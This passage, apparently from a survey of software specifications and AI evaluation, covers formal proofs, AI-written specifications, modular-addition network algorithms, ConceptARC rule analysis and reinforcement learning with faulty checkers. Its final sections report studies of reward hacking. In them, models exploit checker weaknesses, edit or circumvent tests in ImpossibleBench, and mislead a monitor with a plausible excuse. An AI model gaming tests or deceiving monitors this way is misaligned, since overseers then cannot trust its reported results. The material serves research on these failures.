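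According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. They show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (an assertion is a condition that the test's author wrote into the code). Fuzzing alone could not establish this because there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs of just eight bytes, and a machine trying a million a second would need more than 580,000 years to test them all.

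The proofs also led to repairs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

SWE-bench also reused existing tests, and many of them turned out to be over-strict. Fuzz tests are more likely to be over-lenient, because most of them check for little besides crashes. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could pass, much as the empty list passes the weak sorting specification. One of Claude's patches could likewise stop a library's crashes by removing a feature, so someone has to check by other means that the patched library still works as intended.

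Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, so nobody has to read their 180 million lines, but people still have to review the converted properties and the formal models of the processor and of Linux. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing previously unpublished trusted components, along with the proofs for code that needed no changes, and has invited others to verify the work independently.

The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs on a modeled RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They do not cover bugs that arise when a program loads other libraries as it runs or when real hardware misbehaves. Other parts of the same libraries may also have bugs.

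Two smaller results in the project used more demanding specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for that format, so avoiding crashes would not be enough. It also wrote a verified interpreter for part of the Python language. That proof depends on a formal description of how Python behaves, so the developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the remaining differences were known edge cases.

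Google DeepMind gave people a larger part in writing the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Other agents wrote the proofs, which counted only if Lean accepted them against the approved specifications, so a prover could not make its task easier by weakening the statement. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules, which leaves about one line to review for every 250 lines of proof.

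Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should name the properties they have proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". A dispute over a cryptography library from the company Cryspen supports this suggestion. Symbolic Software (2026) alleged that the library's specification of an encryption standard had contained an error since August 2024. It also said that Cryspen had assumed without proof that the code matched the specification, while a status page listed the component as verified. Bhargavan (2026), writing for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, said that being precise about such guarantees was important and that the company had begun revising its documentation.

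### Specifications written by AI

Most software has no formal specification, and developers increasingly ask language models to write one. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a specification that a model wrote for a program that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become *some* capital letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into Q would pass. The precondition excluded valid characters such as "+" and "~". The actual program was correct, and the verifier accepted it without reporting an error.

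The faulty precondition is too strong because it rules out inputs that the program should handle. This makes the specification as a whole weaker, since the program may do anything when it receives a "+". Repairing either part of the specification would make the program harder to verify.

Weak specifications are common. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) measured the conditions that models insert into correct programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, scored 0.89 for writing conditions that ran and 0.63 for conditions that held when the program was correct, but only 0.26 for rejecting programs that the researchers had deliberately broken. One useless condition required the length of a list to be at least zero.

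Newer models do better but still make both kinds of mistake. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) compared AI-written specifications for 110 Dafny programs with expert-written ones. In separate attempts at one program, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was correct. The program passed verification with all three, and only test cases revealed which were wrong.

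AI models are not reliable reviewers of specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications written for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. They also describe a model that was asked to specify how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies consistent. The model essentially reproduced the specification from the research paper behind the method. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

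Test cases can check a specification more directly. *ATLAS* (2025), a system for producing verified programs, tests each specification against outputs known to be right and against altered ones. For the input 3, 1, 3, a sorting specification should accept 1, 3, 3 and reject both 1, 3 and the empty list. A specification that requires only that the output be in order accepts all three, which exposes the fault. The unwanted requirement that equal items keep their original order is harder to find this way, because the tests must include an acceptable output in which two equal records have changed places.

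Other evaluators require a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference, which can reject good specifications. Two reasonable specifications can differ wherever the original description leaves a choice open. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, one author may exclude empty lists and another may require the answer 0 for them, so the two specifications cannot be proved equivalent. According to ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research, researchers judged Claude Code's specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark that uses this method, but the automatic comparison accepted only 81.3%.

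## Modular addition and ConceptARC: judging the method as well as the answer

A specification for a sorting program usually describes only the output, so the programmer can choose the method. But sometimes a person has a particular method in mind, and a system gets the right answers in a different way. Small neural networks that do modular addition are a simple example, because researchers can check every answer and look inside the networks to see how they work.

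### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. For any numbers a and b and modulus p, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

One natural way to do modular addition is to turn each number into an angle, add the angles, and see where the result falls on the circle. Researchers had already found this "clock" method in one kind of network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method, which the paper calls the "pizza".

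In both methods, the network places the numbers from 0 to 58 around a circle, with each number a at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk/p.

The angles are in radians, so 2π is a full turn. The whole number k, known as the *frequency*, lies between 1 and p − 1 and sets the spacing. If k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order. If k = 2, each number is two places beyond the one before it. The network then scores every candidate answer c and picks the one with the highest score:

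- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 59 is prime, the clock score reaches 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of 59, so only the right answer c gets that score. The pizza formula multiplies the clock score by a factor that does not depend on c, which shrinks all the scores in the same proportion. The right answer therefore still scores highest unless the factor is zero.

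The extra factor comes from a simpler calculation. The clock method has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, because cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The pizza method averages the coordinates, which gives the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center of the circle, so the network can work out the sum from the line. The areas nearest to each line look like slices of pizza. The distance from the center to the midpoint is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the extra factor.

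The pizza method is weak when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, although their sums are 8 and 10, so the factor is zero and all 12 candidates tie. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to 0.027. The right answer then leads by so little that small errors in the network's calculations can change the result.

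A network can repair this by adding the scores from several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be closer together on another. The main circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. For 30 + 4, the factors on these circles are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34. The first circle contributes almost nothing, but the other two still favor 34. The network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers kept only one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

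### Identifying a network's method

The clock and pizza networks both got every sum right, so their methods could not be told apart by their answers. Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores instead. The right answer's score depends on the distance between a and b in the pizza formula but not in the clock formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values mean that distance matters more, the pizza network measured 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The researchers also compared how small changes to the network's representations of a and of b affected the scores. The effects were 99% similar in the pizza network and 33% similar in the clock network.

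Which method a network learned depended partly on attention, a mechanism that lets a network vary how much weight it gives each input. Networks with full attention tended to learn the clock method, while those with fixed, equal weights tended to learn the pizza method. But only about a third of the single-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves.

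McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency similarly favors a group of candidate answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

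This also explains why a few frequencies are enough. For addition modulo 59, the paper's formula gives five randomly chosen frequencies at least a 90% chance of making the right answer's total clock score, which is 5, exceed every other score by more than 0.5. A modulus a million times larger would need only 16 frequencies.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, the supposed clock network arranged pairs of numbers in a filled disc, as the pizza method would, rather than around the edge of a circle. They conclude that the two networks use the same algorithm and that the clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally in practice. Still, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026)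 cites both the clock and the pizza as evidence that more than one algorithm can solve the task.

The disagreement is partly about how much detail counts as part of a method. Both networks satisfy a request for "a network that combines several frequencies", but perhaps neither satisfies a request for one that multiplies the coordinates as in the clock formula. A checker using Zhong and colleagues' measurements would pass one network and fail the other, which would be a mistake if both work the same way.

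The network's method does not matter to a person who only wants the sums. A computer can check all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions in an instant. If the network answers every one correctly, rejecting it for using the pizza method would be a false rejection, unless the person also wanted a particular method.

### What ConceptARC measures

Most tasks have too many possible inputs to test every one. One example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles created by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection of 480 puzzles of this kind about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

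ARC is supposed to measure humanlike abstract reasoning, but evaluators normally check only the final grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to state their rule in words as well. Members of the team then sorted the rules into three groups:

- correct and intended, if the rule used the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind;
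- correct but unintended, if it fit all the demonstrations in some other way;
- incorrect, if it did not fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of the grid. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each color. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and choose the second smallest. This rule fit the demonstrations and gave the right answer, but the numbers were arbitrary labels. If a row of colors is numbered 2, 5, 8, the middle color is 5, and Claude's rule also gives 5. If the same colors appear as 5, 2, 8, the middle color is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

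The table shows results for models that could also run Python code. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
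| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Humans | Images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When given the tasks as text, o3 slightly outscored the human participants. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for humans, or 9% when unclear human answers are left out. The comparison is uneven because people saw colors rather than numbers, so they couldn't use numerical patterns. Nobody has tested whether people given the text version would also use those patterns. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in AI also relied on scores from the text version.

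When the puzzles were presented as images, the grid scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated that rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, whether or not its grid was correct, but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object.

Some text answers failed only because of their format. In a run without Python, Claude's score rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted grids with extra brackets or different separators.

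A stated rule is weaker evidence of a model's method than the measurements inside the addition networks, because a model may describe one method and use another. The rules did match the grids in more than 90% of the cases the team could assess. But when the researchers ran a smaller set of puzzles three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category for only about 55% of the puzzles. An unintended rule on one attempt may therefore not show how the model usually approaches the puzzle.

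### Why examples do not settle the rule

The designers of a ConceptARC puzzle know which rule they intended, but the solver sees only a few demonstrations, and more than one rule can fit them. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a general argument of this kind in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, *quus*:

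- if x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y;
- otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus and addition equally well, but by quus the answer is 5. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this argument to language models, which also learn from a finite number of past uses. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) restates Kripke's conclusion as the claim that any function that fits the observed examples can validly continue them.

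Kripke's skeptic claims that no fact about you shows that you meant addition rather than quus. An evaluator needs only the weaker claim that the examples alone do not reveal the author's intent, since the evaluator can often ask the author.

Kripke reads Wittgenstein as answering that rules depend on a shared practice. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains, people learn to continue "in the same way" through examples, correction and common habits. Few scholars think this was Wittgenstein's own solution, but it fits ARC well. Chollet designed the puzzles for solvers who share human assumptions, including a preference for simple rules about objects, numbers and basic geometry.

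However, a preference for simplicity does not always identify one rule. "Choose the middle color" is simple for someone looking at a picture, but "choose the second-smallest number" is not much more complicated for a system that receives a list of numbers.

People can also extend the same examples differently. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe an ARC puzzle with grids three cells wide, where each row has one gray cell whose position determines the row's new color. Researchers had written two programs to generate more examples of this puzzle. One kept the grids three cells wide, while the other made wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both programs fit the original demonstrations, but a solver would have little reason to guess the rule for wider grids.

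More examples help in practice. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on three demonstrations of each of 1,600 new puzzles, then gave it ten test grids per puzzle. It solved all ten for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations per puzzle, this rose to 58.3%. The extra examples eliminated more wrong rules, although the network may also have benefited simply from more training data.

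### When an unintended method is a fault

An unintended method is clearly a fault if it fails on cases the user cares about, and many of the unintended ConceptARC rules did. Beger and colleagues' percentages for the text puzzles imply that the three models gave 312 correct but unintended rules, and that 158 of these (51%) came with the right grid. For intended rules, the figure was 686 of 772 (89%). Harder puzzles may have caused some of this difference by leading models both to unusual rules and to careless mistakes. But the grids usually matched the stated rules, so many of the failures probably came from the rules themselves.

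The team also tested directly whether the number labels mattered. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2, they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's scores in two runs on the original ARC fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. The symbols may also have been harder for it to process. Either explanation would matter to a user whose data came in an unfamiliar format.

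Testing a rule on several grids gives better evidence than testing it on one. In Mondorf and colleagues' experiments, the best language model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. Some of these failures may be mistakes in applying the right rule. If a model knew the rule and got each grid right 95% of the time, it would solve all ten only about 60% of the time. The researchers also found that 6.2% of the puzzles they first generated were inconsistent or ambiguous, and corrected them before the test.

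The method also matters when the user cannot check the answers, because the user then has to judge whether the method is likely to work. A strange method for modular addition does little harm, since anyone can check the sum with ordinary arithmetic. For a puzzle about finding the repeating part of a pattern, o3 gave a five-step procedure that removed the background color and shortened the remaining rows and columns. It worked on the demonstrations, but a reader would struggle to predict what it would do to a new grid.

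Finally, the user may have requested a particular method. A teacher who sets an exercise on merge sort can reasonably reject a quicksort program, even if its output is perfect, but should state the requirement in the exercise. A student told only to "sort this list" cannot know about it. Beger and colleagues asked the models for a rule that explained the demonstrations, and they do not consider the unintended rules incorrect. They use these rules as evidence that a high score may not reflect the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Similarly, CORE-Bench's reviewers accepted unforeseen methods as long as the agent actually computed the result.

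### Cases that nobody thought to test

A critic could reply that an unintended method may fail in cases that nobody thought to test. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the color with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This works because the shapes above hide part of the bottom one. According to Beger and colleagues, the rule fits the demonstrations and would also give the right answer on all of the puzzle's test grids. But a thin diagonal line also has a low density, so the rule could choose such a line even if it were at the top, and the benchmark would not reveal the mistake.

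Random testing can miss such cases. If a method fails on one input in a thousand, 100 random tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. An evaluator who knows the method can search more efficiently by testing inputs where it is likely to fail, such as numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle for the pizza formula, or a stack with a thin shape on top for the density rule. Examining the method is therefore useful even when the user cares only about the answers.

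Evaluators can also test whether a model can use its rule in other ways. In *PotARCin*, models have to write the rule as a program, recognize valid examples, create a new one, repair a faulty one, and find a possible input for a given output. Five leading models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the original ARC puzzles but passed all five tests for only 21% to 58%. Part of the drop comes from requiring five successes. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. Some "faulty" examples may also be valid under another rule that fits the demonstrations.

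The critic's worry about untested cases applies to intended methods too. "Choose the middle color," the intended rule for the color puzzle, gives no clear answer for a row with an even number of colors. To show that an unintended method is worse, the critic needs to find a case that matters to the user where the unintended method fails and the intended one does not.

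## Training with faulty checkers: what models learn

When a benchmark's checker wrongly rejects an answer, the model loses a point but does not change, and an evaluator can restore the point later. In reinforcement learning, the verdict is the reward, so the same mistake can make the model less likely to give that answer again. Training also produces too many verdicts for anyone to review them all. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 5,000 mathematics questions, with eight answers to each question and 12 passes through the set, which required about 480,000 verdicts per run.

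A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses the same calculation as the two-positions example. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's *advantage*. In the examples below, the checker gives a reward of 1 or 0. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

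### Correct answers in an unexpected form

To check answers in mathematics, developers often use a *rule-based checker*, a program that compares a final answer with the reference answer, using handwritten rules to recognize equivalent expressions. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of these checkers on answers from a DeepSeek model. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct, and its judgments closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

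When the rule-based checkers accepted an answer, it was correct at least 98% of the time, but they rejected many correct answers. The table shows the share of correct answers that each checker accepted in four collections of mathematics problems and one of general science problems.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
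| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The checker rejected the model's answer of 45° for an angle that the reference gave as π/4. It also rejected n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the reference gave the equivalent C(n,4), the number of ways to choose four things from n. False rejections were more common with stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

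Xu and colleagues started from the rejections. They collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and had two language models review them. Both models judged 87,000 of the answers, or 38.5%, to be correct. The researchers then read 200 of these and disagreed with only one. Some pairs differ only in notation or wording:

| Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| 10³ | 1000 |
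| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 |
| 1, 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Any odd number of participants | odd |

Other examples in their list are debatable. For example, the answer 85.71 is not equal to the reference 600/7, so a teacher who wanted an exact value could reasonably reject it.

The paper's abstract describes the 38.5% as a share of all the model's answers, but it is a share of the rejected ones. The researchers generated about a million answers, four to each of about 250,000 problems. If nearly all the answers the checker accepted were correct, it rejected about one correct answer in ten, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results.

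A checker's results can depend heavily on its settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors in training. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. Two configurations of the same library gave different results on about half of these answers.

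### The gain from a better checker

A language model can recognize equivalent answers that no rule covers. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the rules had rejected. A model trained with this combined checker averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone, though training took about 26% longer. In general science, where the rules had missed more than half of the correct answers, a combined checker raised the score on graduate-level questions from 41.4% to 45.0%.

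Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to do the same job. With it, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 51.8% to 54.5% over four benchmarks. Almost all of this gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to verify. The average on the other three rose by only 0.2 points. The researchers also chose training questions on which the old checker was known to fail, so an ordinary set of questions would probably show a smaller benefit. But they marked the other three benchmarks with the old rule-based checker, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

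Both results suggest that repairs help most where the rules are least reliable. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when the training answers are hard to verify.

False rejections do particular harm early in training, when correct answers are rare. If a model solves a hard question once in eight attempts and the checker rejects that attempt, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from its correct answer. In Xu and colleagues' early training steps, the rule-based checker found no correct answer for about 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the reviewing models.

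### Random errors

Suppose a checker makes its mistakes at random. Let α be the false acceptance rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and let β be the false rejection rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. Let the true reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward the checker gives is then

- 1 − β for a correct answer, and
- α for a wrong answer.

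A single formula covers both cases:

average reward = α + (1 − α − β) × true reward.

The first α is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the training program subtracts the group's average, leaving the true reward multiplied by 1 − α − β. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, but training still favors the correct answer. If α + β equals 1, correct and wrong answers earn the same on average. If both rates are 0.6, a correct answer earns 0.4 on average and a wrong one earns 0.6, so training favors wrong answers.

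GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which checker errors change. If half the answers in a large group are correct, the average advantage of correct answers is 2 points higher than that of wrong ones with a perfect checker, and about 1.22 points higher with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to work out how a model changes over time. Let p be the share of its answers that are wrong, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplified model of training,

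dp/dt = −η × (1 − α − β)/σ × p²(1 − p)².

If α + β is below 1, the right side is negative, so the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. Random errors then affect how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy.

The delay can be very long, however. Under a perfect checker, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², but with any random false rejections it falls only as 1/t. Reducing the remaining mistakes to a hundredth therefore multiplies the training time by about 10 under a perfect checker and by about 100 with random false rejections. A nearly perfect model gets almost identical rewards from a perfect checker, so σ is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the effect of each real mistake. Random rejections keep σ large, which prevents this magnification.

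Experiments partly support the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python and added artificial errors to its rewards. The model's accuracy rose when α + β was below 1 and fell when the sum was above 1. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for 25 combinations of error rates between 5% and 50%. The best average test score in each run was at least 0.85, except in the three runs where α + β was 0.9 or more. Nearly all the results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

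Real training runs stop long before the theoretical limit, and some models learn poorly when the rewards contain errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, one Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it scored after training with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

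The Qwen results may also make training look more robust than it is. Random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, improved one Qwen model's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the benchmark's problems were in Qwen's training data, since the model could complete more than half of them from their openings. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

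### Errors that follow a pattern

A checker's errors can be systematic. A rule that does not recognize degrees, for example, will reject 45° every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that software tests also repeat their mistakes on the same tasks, whereas most studies of robustness assume random errors.

In a group of eight answers, for example, four are wrong and four are correct, but the checker does not recognize the form of two of the correct ones. The rewards are therefore 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43.

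| Answers | Advantage with correct marking | Advantage with the faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, in the accepted form | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two correct, in the rejected form | +1 | −0.58 |
| Four wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

The rejected correct answers get the same advantage as the wrong ones. The two accepted answers are reinforced more strongly than they would be under correct marking, because success looks rarer than it is.

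If the two rejections were random, they would fall on different answers the next time. Over many such groups, each correct answer would average (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about +0.58, so training would still favor both forms. A fixed rule rejects the same form every time, so the model learns to avoid it.

A checker that rejects some forms of a correct answer may do little harm if the model only learns to write π/4 instead of 45°. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker rejected answers in English and the model began answering in Chinese. The harm is greater if the checker rejects a different method of solving the problem, since the model may stop using a method that would have worked better on other problems. When a checker rejected correct answers across a whole category of questions, the model's progress stalled.

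Overall error rates can hide such problems. If the answer keys are wrong for 10 of 100 questions, the checker's average performance may still look good, but on those ten it always rejects the correct answer and accepts the keyed mistake. The formula then has to apply to each question separately, and for these ten the direction of learning can reverse. Gupta and Joshi report that training on wrong keys taken from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

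### Patterns a model can exploit

False acceptances that follow a pattern can do more damage. In controlled arithmetic experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that different patterns could slow learning, halt it or make performance collapse, and that the overall error rate did not reliably predict which would happen. Gupta and Joshi report that in these experiments, when the checker accepted every answer containing a certain word, the model's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

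The formula fails here because α depends on both the checker and the answers the model currently gives. Suppose the word appears at first in 2% of wrong answers, so α is 0.02 and the checker looks excellent. If half the model's answers are correct, an answer without the word earns 0.5 on average and an answer with it earns 1. Training therefore makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, α is 1 and correctness no longer affects the reward.

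Huang and colleagues saw this happen with a checker they had not sabotaged. They trained a small language model to judge answers more accurately and replaced the untrained version with it. After about 450 training steps, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model being trained had found meaningless responses that the checker accepted. In a second experiment, the model trained with this checker reached a best benchmark average of 55.5%, below the 58.7% reached with the rule-based checker, despite the latter's false rejections. A different model-based checker, which gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, showed no sign of being exploited.

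A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore does not fully predict how it will perform in training. A rule-based checker that rejects 10% of correct answers may be safer than a more accurate language model with an exploitable weakness. But a model does not exploit every pattern of checker error. Gupta and Joshi describe weak programming tests that raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow and accuracy on other tasks barely changed.

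Developers may not notice exploitation from the rewards alone, since a wrongly accepted answer earns the same reward of 1 as a correct one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect accepted errors. They propose auditing some answers with a separate source of information about correctness. In their experiments, adding feedback from these partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

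### Tests that contradict the task

An over-strict test can also reward exploitation. Suppose no honest solution can pass a test, and a model makes seven honest attempts and one that gets around the test. Each honest attempt gets an advantage of −0.38, and the one that gets around the test gets +2.65, the highest value possible in a group of eight. If all eight attempts are honest, the rewards are all zero and the task doesn't change the model. Such a task can therefore teach a model to get around tests but never to be honest. The faulty SWE-bench tests could have this effect if a developer used them for training.

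In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often finished models behave this way. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected result, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added another that contradicted it.

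The models could read and edit the tests and submit several times. Their instructions were to follow the written task, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. An honest model should score 0%, so the researchers call the pass rate the "cheating rate". Models passed either by changing the tests or by writing code that satisfied the tests but not the written task.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Pass rates were far lower on the self-contained problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

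The results on conflicting tests are better evidence of dishonesty than those on one-off tests. To validate the altered SWE-bench tests, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the original contributor's patch failed them. But many SWE-bench descriptions leave details open, so a different honest patch might still pass a one-off test. Two contradictory tests usually rule this out. In one of the paper's examples, however, the two tests check for different words in an error message, so a message containing both words would pass.

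The pass rate also depended on the wording of the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed 92% under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest one. For o3, the strictest prompt reduced the pass rate from above 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so "cheating" is a harsh word for choosing the tests.

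The researchers then let models that found an error in a task end the run by submitting a set phrase asking for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Shorter runs probably explain little of this, because allowing repeated submissions had raised the average rate only from 33% to 38%. Evidently, the OpenAI models could often recognize the conflict and would report it when they had an approved way to do so. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly reduced performance on the unaltered tasks.

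Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but also made models worse at the original tasks. Monitoring was less reliable. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read the records of runs, the models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the self-contained problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, a monitor accepted a model's explanation that it was preserving compatibility with older code, although the result contradicted the task.

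ImpossibleBench did not train any models, so it cannot show what caused the behavior. Training on faulty tests is one possible cause. Another is that models learn from sound tests to treat passing as the goal.

### Siding with the grader

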